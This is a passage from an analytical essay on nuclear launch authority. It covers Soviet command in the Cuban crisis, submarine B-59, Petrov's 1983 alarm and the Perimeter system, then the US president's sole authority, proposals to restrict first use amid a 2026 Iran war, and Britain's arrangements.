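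A second document with the same date would have let Pliyev use tactical nuclear weapons against an American invasion if he had lost contact with Moscow and, Kramer adds, if every other means of defence had proved insufficient. The draft closely resembled the advance instructions that American commanders already held, but Malinovsky never signed it, probably because Khrushchev had not approved it.

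General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders the same authority orally before they left for Cuba. Other Soviet veterans have said so. But Kramer concludes that Pliyev had no authority to order nuclear use at any time during the crisis.

The Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, considered the question again on the night of 22 October, as President Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles. Notes of the meeting record a proposal to hold back all atomic weapons at first but to use the tactical ones against an airborne assault (National Security Archive, 1962). The order sent at 23.30 did not include the exception for tactical weapons. In *Telegram TROSTNIK (REED—USSR Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), which used code names for both men, Malinovsky told Pliyev to repel a landing with all his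 forces except the long-range missiles and "all Beloborodov's cargo", meaning the nuclear warheads.

Four days later, by Kramer's account, Pliyev apparently told Moscow that Fidel Castro wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike and that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him prepare the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans landed. Moscow refused both requests. At 16.30 on 27 October, Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962) that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons of any type without orders from Moscow.

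The National Security Archive takes this last telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow would hardly have been so emphatic unless it feared that commanders thought they had authority to fire. Kramer's case rests partly on Pliyev's request, because Pliyev would not have needed to ask for authority he already had. The two accounts can be partly reconciled if Malinovsky gave oral permission in the summer and withdrew it on 22 October, since Pliyev would then have had reason to ask for it back on the 26th. But no signed document supports the oral permission, and officers who describe it decades later may be remembering what they expected to do.

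It is harder to say whether Pliyev's troops would have obeyed the ban during an invasion. The National Security Archive thinks they would almost certainly have fired tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo. That seems too confident, given two explicit orders against firing them, but there is some reason to doubt that the troops would have obeyed. On 27 October, Soviet troops shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, although their rules allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. Nobody in Moscow was sure what had happened, and Khrushchev thought Castro had given the order.

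Moscow at first planned to leave the tactical warheads in Cuba, and in early November Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining weapons. He changed his mind as Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that the country had tactical nuclear weapons. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an "unpublished law", which he had most likely made up, prevented the Soviet Union from transferring them.

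Kramer argues that the crisis strengthened Moscow's determination to keep all nuclear decisions for itself and to add technical locks to its procedures. Since the late 1950s, the Soviet Union had been supplying its East European allies with missiles and aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons, but Soviet troops held all the warheads, and local officials could not enter the storage bunkers.

### Three accounts of submarine B-59

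Soviet naval crews took custody of their nuclear weapons when they sailed. Four diesel submarines left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American ships and aircraft, their crews unaware of the nuclear torpedoes, hunted the submarines and dropped practice depth charges to signal them to surface. The submarines had poor radio contact with Moscow, and their crews followed the crisis through fragments of American public broadcasts.

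On 27 October an American carrier group cornered the submarine B-59, commanded by Valentin Savitsky. Vasili Arkhipov, its brigade's chief of staff, was also on board. Witnesses gave different accounts of what happened next.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on B-59, says in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that the crisis happened while the submarine was submerged. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was above 45°C and men were fainting from bad air. After about four hours of explosions, Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff, lost his temper. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Then he calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

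Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different account in a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) describes. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced, and American aircraft were flying low over it, shining searchlights and firing their guns. Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the way down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still in the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer.

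In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk in Moscow, Arkhipov also said the danger came after the submarine surfaced, but he did not describe any order. He said the searchlights had blinded the captain, who "physically could not give any orders", and by the time the captain could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov mentioned the emergency dive only as something that might have happened. He did not discuss the nuclear torpedo or mention any part he had played in calming Savitsky.

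Savitsky had died by then. Ketov was not on B-59, and Orlov did not see the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov was there, but he was clearly protecting the navy, since he called the first newspaper report of the incident part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. Two other B-59 officers support the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but they did not witness the exchange either. Savitsky probably did give some such order, but it is much less certain that it reached anyone who could carry it out.

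In a popular version of the story, Arkhipov had a formal veto. The National Interest's *Exposed* says two officers' approval would normally have been enough to launch, but that Arkhipov's presence gave him a say. Orlov mentions only a consultation, and Arkhipov cited no rule requiring three officers to agree. The instructions he quoted let a captain use conventional weapons if attacked. Whichever account is right, it was luck that a calm senior officer was aboard.

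The submarine commanders kept the incident from their superiors too. Their draft report for a debriefing in Moscow, written that December, probably by Arkhipov, contains long complaints about American harassment but omits the episode on B-59. The Soviet leadership could hardly correct a weakness in its command system if the officers who had seen it did not report it.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

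By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had missiles in silos with their warheads installed, so it could no longer protect its main force by keeping crews and warheads apart. A government commission chose to rely on retaliating after an attack had landed. The designers of the new command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders several minutes to decide before the first warheads arrived, and the satellites it began developing in the early 1970s could not add much time.

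Those satellites, known as Oko, entered service in December 1982, although Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes the system as not fully ready. In September 1983 the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, and relations were very tense (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a software engineer who helped maintain the system, was on duty at its control centre south of Moscow.

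Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more and raised the warning to a missile attack. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the total as five. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual image showed no launch. Petrov told the command centre above him that the alarm was false.

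He explained afterwards that a surprise attack had seemed unlikely even then, that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that he knew the system was new and unreliable. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov's duty was to assess the warning and report it. He could not launch anything, and two more command centres stood between his own and the General Staff. The computer's alarm had probably already gone all the way up the chain automatically, so his report gave the officers at the top a reason to disbelieve it. Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, because false alarms reached them fairly often. He finds no evidence that they were considering acting on it. If they had acted, they would at most have sent a "preliminary command", which makes a launch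 physically possible but does not order one.

In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The programme simulated a Chinese missile attack. The alarm reached the General Staff, and an army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to about thirty command centres of the rocket forces. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and did not comply.

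Podvig argues persuasively that Petrov did not avert a nuclear war, but his argument depends on officers having thought an attack unlikely. Nearly all the former Soviet officials in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* said they had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Later in 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, Soviet nuclear forces went on combat alert, according to a rocket forces general in an interview from the National Security Archive (2018). Officers might have found the same five dots on a screen more convincing during that alert.

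### How Perimeter was meant to work

Leaders who plan to retaliate only after absorbing an attack need some assurance that retaliation will follow even if they are killed. Perimeter, in service from about 1985, was one of the systems that provided it. In a test on 13 November 1984, a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) reports that Western satellites observed both launches but nobody paid them much attention.

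Podvig's description draws heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet rocket forces officer who wrote a book about nuclear command. When a warning reached the General Staff, the duty officer would set up a conference call between the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command. Until then, the forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The command connected the channels that would carry such an order and gave a reserve command post authority to issue one under certain conditions.

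The reserve post had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. It could then fire command rockets, which would transmit the launch order to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a later and weaker source, adds that three officers staffed the bunker and that the system used seismic, light and air-pressure data to look for explosions.

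| Step | Human or automatic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the preliminary command | Human: several leaders must agree | Podvig, citing Yarynich |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | Automatic sensors | Beudot |
| Establishing that the leaders and General Staff are out of contact | Task of the reserve post; how much its crew judged is unknown | Podvig, citing Yarynich |
| Ordering retaliation | Human; planners discussed an automatic mode | Podvig, citing Soviet documents |
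| Relaying the order to the silos | Automatic, by command rocket | Podvig and Beudot |
| Launching the surviving missiles | Automatic, even if the silo crews are dead | Beudot |

In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed something like what the name "Dead Hand" suggests, a machine that would destroy the United States by itself. The leadership would have switched on an automatic mode in a period of acute threat and told the adversary that it had done so. Researchers have since studied this kind of automated nuclear threat in experiments. Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support among top leaders and that the system never operated this way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide.

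### Waiting, and who decides afterwards

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who fears that a first strike will destroy both the government and the missiles has a strong reason to launch on warning. If retaliation is assured, the leader can instead send the preliminary command and wait to see whether anything explodes, so a false alarm does not lead to a launch. Podvig adds that Soviet planners did not need most of their weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

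This argument is good, but it probably gives Perimeter too much credit. The Soviet Union had decided against relying on launch on warning more than a decade before the system entered service, when American missiles were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos. Backup command posts and other communication channels also helped. In the early 1980s, while it was building Perimeter, the Soviet Union was also preparing to retaliate sooner, during an attack but only after the first explosions.

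The main objection to Perimeter is that it leaves the last decision to a few duty officers whom nobody outside the system could name. Khrushchev had refused, at least on paper, to let a general in Cuba decide whether to use battlefield weapons, yet under Perimeter a bunker crew might have to decide whether to fire most of what remained of the Soviet arsenal. The crew would have this authority only after the leaders had sent the preliminary command, so it was narrower than the authority American commanders had under their standing instructions. But the leaders might send that command readily because it was not an order to launch.

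The conditions also give less protection than they seem to. If a false report of explosions and a loss of communications with Moscow each had an independent one in a hundred chance of happening during an alarm, both would happen in only one in ten thousand alarms. But a single real warhead that hit Moscow by accident would meet both conditions at once. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single explosion. If the explosion had killed them, the crew would have had to make that choice, perhaps without being able to find out whether more warheads were coming.

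Some command centres ignored the mistaken alert order in the 1970s, which suggests that Soviet officers did not follow strange orders blindly, but those officers were working in peacetime and could ask their superiors. A Perimeter crew would have neither advantage. If the crew were likely to refuse to launch, leaders could no longer count on the retaliation that was supposed to let them wait before launching themselves.

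Perimeter provided this benefit despite its secrecy, because only Soviet leaders had to know that they could wait. But secrecy made it a weaker deterrent to a strike on Moscow. The Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States how its command system guarded against such a strike.

### Party control without public accountability

Soviet civilian control was strong. Party leaders decided what went to Cuba and overruled the general there. Podvig considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a nuclear launch alone. The American system lacked this check. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, launch authority probably lay with a Defence Council, which was technically a state body but drew its members from the Politburo, according to The Moscow Times.

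Democratic accountability hardly existed. Voters could not remove the leadership, and no independent legislature or press could investigate it. Only the small group that had shared a leader's decisions could remove him, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. The inquiry into the 1983 alarm reported to the defence minister, whose forces had built and run the system. Podvig thinks that secrecy between parts of the nuclear establishment made it harder for them to learn from mistakes, and that outsiders still cannot tell whether they did.

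Collective authority also fails if the people who share it act together against the state. The defence minister helped lead the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that people usually worried about losing control of nuclear weapons from below, to terrorists or a mad battery commander, whereas the coup threatened control at the top. He thought no country had safeguards against desperate leaders.

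Russian officials have since spoken of Perimeter in public. The commander of the rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in a quarrel with President Donald Trump. Neither man explained who could activate it or how much its crew would decide.

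Russia's published doctrine raises doubts about whether its leaders would still wait. The 2020 version allows nuclear use if there is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment adds a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. The attack need not be nuclear. Podvig suspects Moscow may mainly want to keep an attacker uncertain, because Russia's geography still leaves too little time for a considered decision. If Russia has moved to launch on warning, a false alarm like the one in 1983 would be much more dangerous today.

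## The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike

An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, even if every adviser objects. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask senior officers for advice, but they must then pass on and carry out the decision, and neither they nor Congress can overrule it. Soviet leaders, by contrast, probably had to agree among themselves before they could send a nuclear order.

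The usual legal basis for this power is the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, though Knight-Boyle finds that the power rests largely on policy and tradition. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to make this decision, and that "History had given him this power."

Feaver's Senate testimony separates cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. In the first, sensors have detected an attack and the president has minutes to respond. In the second, the president is considering using nuclear weapons first, and there is usually time to talk. The same procedure covers both, although it was designed for a surprise Soviet attack.

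### From warning to launch

Planners settle most of the choices years before a crisis. The president issues guidance on what the nuclear forces should do if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, turn this guidance into more detailed instructions. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then selects targets and assigns weapons to them, and lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. The options go into a "black book" that stays close to the president. Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use in a hurry, so officials produced a simpler version, which a military aide to Bill Clinton compared to a Denny's breakfast menu.

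In an attack, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the missiles' engines almost immediately. Ground stations would send the data to warning teams in Colorado and Nebraska and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The teams would report how confident they were that the attack was real. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts could detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. The radars work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

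Officers would then hold an emergency conference. Knight-Boyle's interviews with two former officials suggest that it would normally start with junior people and add more senior ones, reaching the president last. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officer at the Pentagon centre would probably bring in the president at once. The defence secretary, the chairman and the head of Strategic Command would join if they were reachable. If the president wanted to discuss strikes, the duty officer would start a formal "nuclear decision conference".

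The president could choose an option from the black book, wait, or ask Strategic Command for a new option. Planners could put together a small strike fairly quickly, including a shortened legal review, but a crisis would not leave time to plan a new strike with hundreds of weapons.

To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital rubbish bin after he was shot in 1981. A military aide follows the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds the black book and secure communications equipment.

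The Pentagon centre converts the order into an emergency action message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is authentic and codes that unlock the weapons. The launch crews compare the authentication codes with sealed cards from their safes. Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys. Stopping the launch would therefore require at least four of the five crews to refuse. On a submarine, launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

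### A budget of minutes

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. It also gives Bruce Blair's estimates that the US war room would carry out an order in about a minute, Minuteman missiles would fire in two minutes, and submarines in fifteen. The table subtracts the time each necessary step takes from the flight times. Two of its rows are assumptions, since nobody has published reliable figures for them.

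| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detecting and assessing the launch, reaching the president (assumed) | 5 | 5 |
| Gathering advisers, authenticating the order (assumed) | 4 | 4 |
| Sending the order | 1 | 1 |
| Firing Minuteman missiles | 2 | 2 |
| Left for the briefing and the decision | 18 | 3 |

If Russia launched a missile, the radar reports would arrive at about the time the briefing began. But the president could not count on having all 18 minutes, because a large attack would probably include submarine-launched missiles, which could destroy Washington first. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

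American submarines would need about sixteen minutes to fire after the president's decision, longer than the flight of a missile from a nearby enemy submarine. This delay matters little, because submarines at sea are hard to find and could fire much later. The president faces a deadline because an attacker knows where the missile silos are, and because the command system might not survive to transmit an order.

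### Launching on warning, or waiting

No rule requires the president to launch before an incoming attack lands. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could withstand an initial attack and that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. But the silo-based missiles remain ready to fire within minutes, and a president who waits may lose them.

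William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, an arms control advocate, argue that this vulnerability puts pressure on the president to fire. They would take the missiles off alert and give up the option to launch on warning, so that a false alarm could not start a war before anyone discovered the mistake. In 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents a missile alert. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message cancelling it, which is longer than a missile would take to arrive from Russia. The military had detected no missile and knew the alert was false.

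Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, gave Knight-Boyle two objections to taking missiles off alert. The Minuteman guidance system was built to run continuously and often fails when technicians switch it back on, so nobody knows how much of the force could be restored to service. And if both Russia and the United States had taken missiles off alert, each would race to restore them in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. The mechanical problem should matter less for a new missile designed to be switched off. The race is harder to rule out, but it would be much less dangerous if each side had enough submarines at sea to retaliate even if struck first.

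Weaver also thinks pressure to launch on warning would ease during a crisis, when the United States would send out more submarines and put bombers on alert. That is probably right, but an adversary might mistake those preparations for the start of an attack.

Other analysts defend the prompt option because a president can always decline to use it and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. This argument is reasonable in quiet times but less reassuring during a war, when the warning would seem plausible and advisers would be telling the president that the United States was about to lose hundreds of missiles.

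Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president orders retaliation at once but schedules it for later. This would leave time to discover a false alarm, provided someone could still send a cancellation. She expects the military to resist it because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence. Feaver would gain time with missile defences good enough to stop the first missiles. However, an adversary can respond by building more missiles, and Russia and China already cite American defences as a reason for their new weapons.

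### Advisers without a veto

The defence secretary has no veto over a launch order. The secretary might confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer in the Pentagon centre could do this instead. Whoever confirms the order checks only who gave it and has no authority to judge whether it is wise. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president but does not command the nuclear forces. General John Hyten told senators at his confirmation hearing that, as head of Strategic Command, he would give advice, but the president had the authority to order a launch.

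When missiles are on their way, the fear that an enemy could paralyse the system by killing a second decision-maker is a strong reason to deny both officials a veto. That reason is much weaker when the president wants to strike first, because a delay would then only keep the United States from starting a nuclear war at that time.

However, officers must refuse an unlawful order. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. An officer who disobeys a lawful order, believing it unlawful, can be punished with five years' confinement in peacetime or death in wartime.

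Very few people would know enough to judge whether a strike order is lawful. Missile crews underground see a valid message and cannot find out why the president sent it. Feaver told the Senate that orders arriving through the chain of command are presumed legal. Refusal therefore depends mainly on the senior officers at the Pentagon centre and the head of Strategic Command. The prepared options have already passed legal review, so these officers would find it hard to call one unlawful in itself. They would have to argue that the circumstances did not justify using it.

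General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called unprompted, he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake, and checked with his own operations centre. He would at first have asked for more information without saying "no". Kehler could not imagine senior officers simply carrying out an illegal order, but conceded that it was theoretically possible. The Congressional Research Service also expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

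Kehler's questions would work best against an unprompted order. Weaver is more worried about "the president being erratic in a war", when a case for nuclear use is easier to make. For example, he thinks a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans could be proportionate if planners could show that it would have that effect. In wartime, the same few people who had proposed the strike would supply that evidence.

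Blair, in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, warned that the procedure is so fast, and concentrates so much power in one person, that a president might "railroad" commanders into a first strike that was misguided, illegal or both. Officers could probably slow the process when no attack was coming, as Kehler assumes, but the procedure does not require them to, and a determined president could tell them to stop asking questions.

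### Schlesinger, the Senate hearing and Milley

Some officials have tried to add their own check. In 1974, when Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and close to resigning, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military to check before obeying the president's orders. Goldsmith (2026), a law professor who once ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, gives two versions in *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*. In one, Schlesinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to consult him before carrying out the president's military orders. In the other, he told commanders to check any nuclear launch order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Goldsmith notes that historians still dispute the record.

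In November 2017, after Donald Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", Congress held its first hearing in 41 years on changing the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. Bob Corker, the Republican senator who ran the hearing, denied that it was about any one person, but Democrats used it to air their worries about Trump (Betts and Waxman 2018). The witnesses were Kehler, Feaver and Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official. Kehler said that officers must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. Feaver said that a president acting without provocation would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process.

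Senator Ed Markey answered that the country should not be "trusting the generals to be a check on the President". When a senator asked McKeon whether any policy could limit the president without weakening deterrence, he replied, "I think hard cases make bad law." The hearing produced no new law, but it put on record that the last safeguard against a reckless order was the judgment of a few officers.

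After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. In the last months of Trump's term, he also called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. In a memorandum to Congress in September 2021, Milley wrote that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not to the "chain of command". By his account, the chairman takes part in the decision conference to help authenticate the order and to make sure that the president is "fully informed".

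On this reading, Milley only asked his staff to follow the existing procedure. If the story is true, Schlesinger went further, because he wanted officers to wait for someone's approval. Still, Milley's instruction makes little sense as a precaution unless he hoped to delay or dissuade the president. Neither man could have forced the officers below him to comply.

An officer who insists on the conference, asks the president for reasons and calls the lawyers defends civilian control by giving the elected leader better information. Blocking a lawful order because it seems insane breaches civilian control, even if most people would be grateful. An officer who did so could later block a ceasefire for the same reason. Betts and Waxman consider a safeguard that relies on disobedience without clear legal backing unreliable and bad for the constitution.

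Schlesinger's case is awkward because he was a civilian. His instruction would have kept the decision away from the generals but moved it from an elected president to an appointed secretary. Nobody was properly held to account for it, since historians still disagree half a century later about what he said. Milley at least had to defend himself before the House Armed Services Committee within nine months.

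### Limiting first use

Most people who want to change the law focus on first use, because they accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to first use apart from the law of armed conflict.

The best-known proposal is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025. It would require the president to get approval from Congress before ordering a nuclear first strike, which they regard as plainly an act of war. Knight-Boyle objects that first use can be hard to distinguish from retaliation, that the bill does not address wars already under way, and that presidents often use force without asking Congress. A debate in Congress could also warn the enemy.

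The bill is hardest to defend when an enemy seems about to launch. A president might want to destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground, and Congress could not vote in time. But a mistake would also be most dangerous then, because a strike based on faulty intelligence would start the war it was meant to prevent. Congress could authorise a strike in advance under narrow conditions, much as Eisenhower did for his commanders.

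Betts and Waxman would leave the decision in the executive branch. Under their plan, the defence secretary or their deputy would certify that an order was valid, and the attorney general or their deputy would certify that it was legal. The requirement would not apply if the country were under enemy attack. A similar 2025 bill from Representative Scott Peters would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal.

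Knight-Boyle fears disputes over whether an attack had begun, and thinks it undemocratic to give unelected officials what amounts to a veto. These objections have some merit, but an official who must certify legality may refuse only on legal grounds, and officers already have a duty to refuse illegal orders. The plan would move a difficult legal judgment from a general woken at night to the attorney general, the government's chief lawyer. Its bigger weakness is that the president appoints both certifiers and can dismiss them, so an attorney general chosen for loyalty would probably certify the order.

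Congress can also use its control of money, and some members have proposed barring federal funds for a nuclear first strike. Cutting off funds can eventually stop a long war, which needs continued spending on fuel, ammunition and pay. It would do much less to physically prevent a nuclear strike, because Congress paid for the missiles and the crews' training years ago. The ban would matter mostly for its legal effect, since an officer at the Pentagon centre could cite a statute forbidding the strike instead of relying on a personal judgment of proportionality.

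A declared policy of no first use would be simpler, and bills in both houses of Congress would adopt one. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted to remove both first use and launch on warning from the president's options, and to build a command system that could survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. The Obama and Biden administrations looked for ways to narrow the role of nuclear weapons. The main objection comes from allies without nuclear weapons, who want the United States to keep threatening a nuclear response to devastating non-nuclear attacks. Some of them might build their own weapons if they lost that protection. A president could also quickly reverse a declaration, so no first use would restrain a reckless president only if Congress wrote it into law.

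Knight-Boyle reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Her argument is persuasive for retaliation but seems too pessimistic for first use, because several of her objections, such as the risk that a second decision-maker might be killed, matter much less when no missiles are in the air.

### The constitutional dispute

The founders divided military power between Congress and the president, and authority over a nuclear first strike does not clearly belong to either. The decision seems to belong to Congress if the strike would start a war or greatly expand a limited one, but to the president as commander if it is a choice of weapon in a war Congress has already authorised. Garamendi, who wants a much stronger role for Congress, accepts limits on how closely it should manage operations. He cites an 1866 Supreme Court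 opinion in which Chief Justice Salmon Chase denied that Congress had any power over the conduct of campaigns.

*Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) argues that Congress should pass a statute setting out a process for deliberation between agencies before nuclear use, and that the statute would be constitutional. Requiring the president to consult others interferes less with command than restricting what the president may order. Congress already regulates the arsenal closely. It sets a minimum number of intercontinental missiles, and after accidents in Spain and Greenland it stopped the Air Force from flying training missions with real nuclear weapons. Opponents can reply that none of these laws governs how a president fights a war. No court has settled the constitutional question, and one is unlikely to get the chance before a president gives an order.

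Public opinion favours some kind of change, although pollsters have not asked voters to choose between the bills. In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. But few members of Congress have signed on to the bills, and Dumbacher thought they were unlikely to advance.

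### The war with Iran

The argument became more urgent in 2026, when Trump went to war with Iran without authorisation from Congress. In January he had told the New York Times that only one thing could limit his global powers: "My own morality. My own mind." In March, Goldsmith wrote that he feared the same was true of Trump's power to use nuclear weapons in Iran. He thought most international lawyers would consider most nuclear uses in that war unlawful. But he doubted that this would stop Trump, because the administration's lawyers had accepted the president's contested claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and had approved strikes on boats on that basis.

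This is a serious objection to relying on officers to refuse. If the Justice Department has approved a strike in writing, a general who refuses to carry it out must reject the government's official view of the law and risk a court martial. The objection also weakens the case for certification by the attorney general. Goldsmith thought new legislation was out of reach and urged Congress to press the White House about its aims in the war and extreme scenarios.

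Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in May, in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, that Trump showed many of the psychological characteristics that may lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. Judging anyone's mind from a distance is unreliable, but their warning would matter even if they had misjudged Trump, because every president has sole authority, whatever their temperament.

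Trump said repeatedly that he would not use nuclear weapons. In The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*, he called the idea "a stupid question" on the grounds that Iran was already defeated. In October he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to," according to Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). Later that month, Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) accused him of threatening several times to use them after the midterm elections. More than 200 groups then asked Congress to prevent an attack, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). Altman's *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?* (2026) called the idea absurd and warned that a strike would be a far greater disaster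 for the administration than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Trump's assurances did not bind him, though the political damage from a strike may well have been enough to deter him.

Congress meanwhile struggled to stop even the conventional war. In June the House voted 215–208 and the Senate 50–48 to order American troops out (The Steady State and Curlee, *Hold Fast*, 2026), but the resolution lacked the force of law and the war went on. In November the Senate rejected another attempt to restrict the strikes, although three Republicans joined the Democrats (Israel National News, *Senate rejects bid to restrict Trump's Iran strikes*, 2026). The Democrats had just won the midterms, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, saw no straightforward way to end the conflict. On 1 December three Democratic senators proposed cutting off the war's funding (Office of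 Senator Jeff Merkley, *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding*, 2026).

A first-use law would face many of the same obstacles. The president could veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A president who had started one war without Congress might also ignore the law. But a nuclear first strike needs the immediate cooperation of a few senior officers, whereas soldiers can fight a conventional war for months while lawyers argue over whether it is legal. A clear statute would give those officers firmer grounds to refuse than they have now.

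## Britain, India and Pakistan: prime ministers, submarine crews and armies

Formally, civilian governments in Britain, India and Pakistan decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the prime minister either makes the decision or chairs the body that does. How much control this gives civilians in practice depends on who holds the weapons and codes, and on whether the prime minister can dismiss the people who hold them.

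### Who gives the order in Britain

Britain's nuclear weapons are Trident missiles on four submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. Only the prime minister can authorise their use, and the cabinet need not agree. A defence minister told the House of Commons in February 2026 that this would hold even if Britain fired as part of a NATO response, according to Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Deterrent* (2026).

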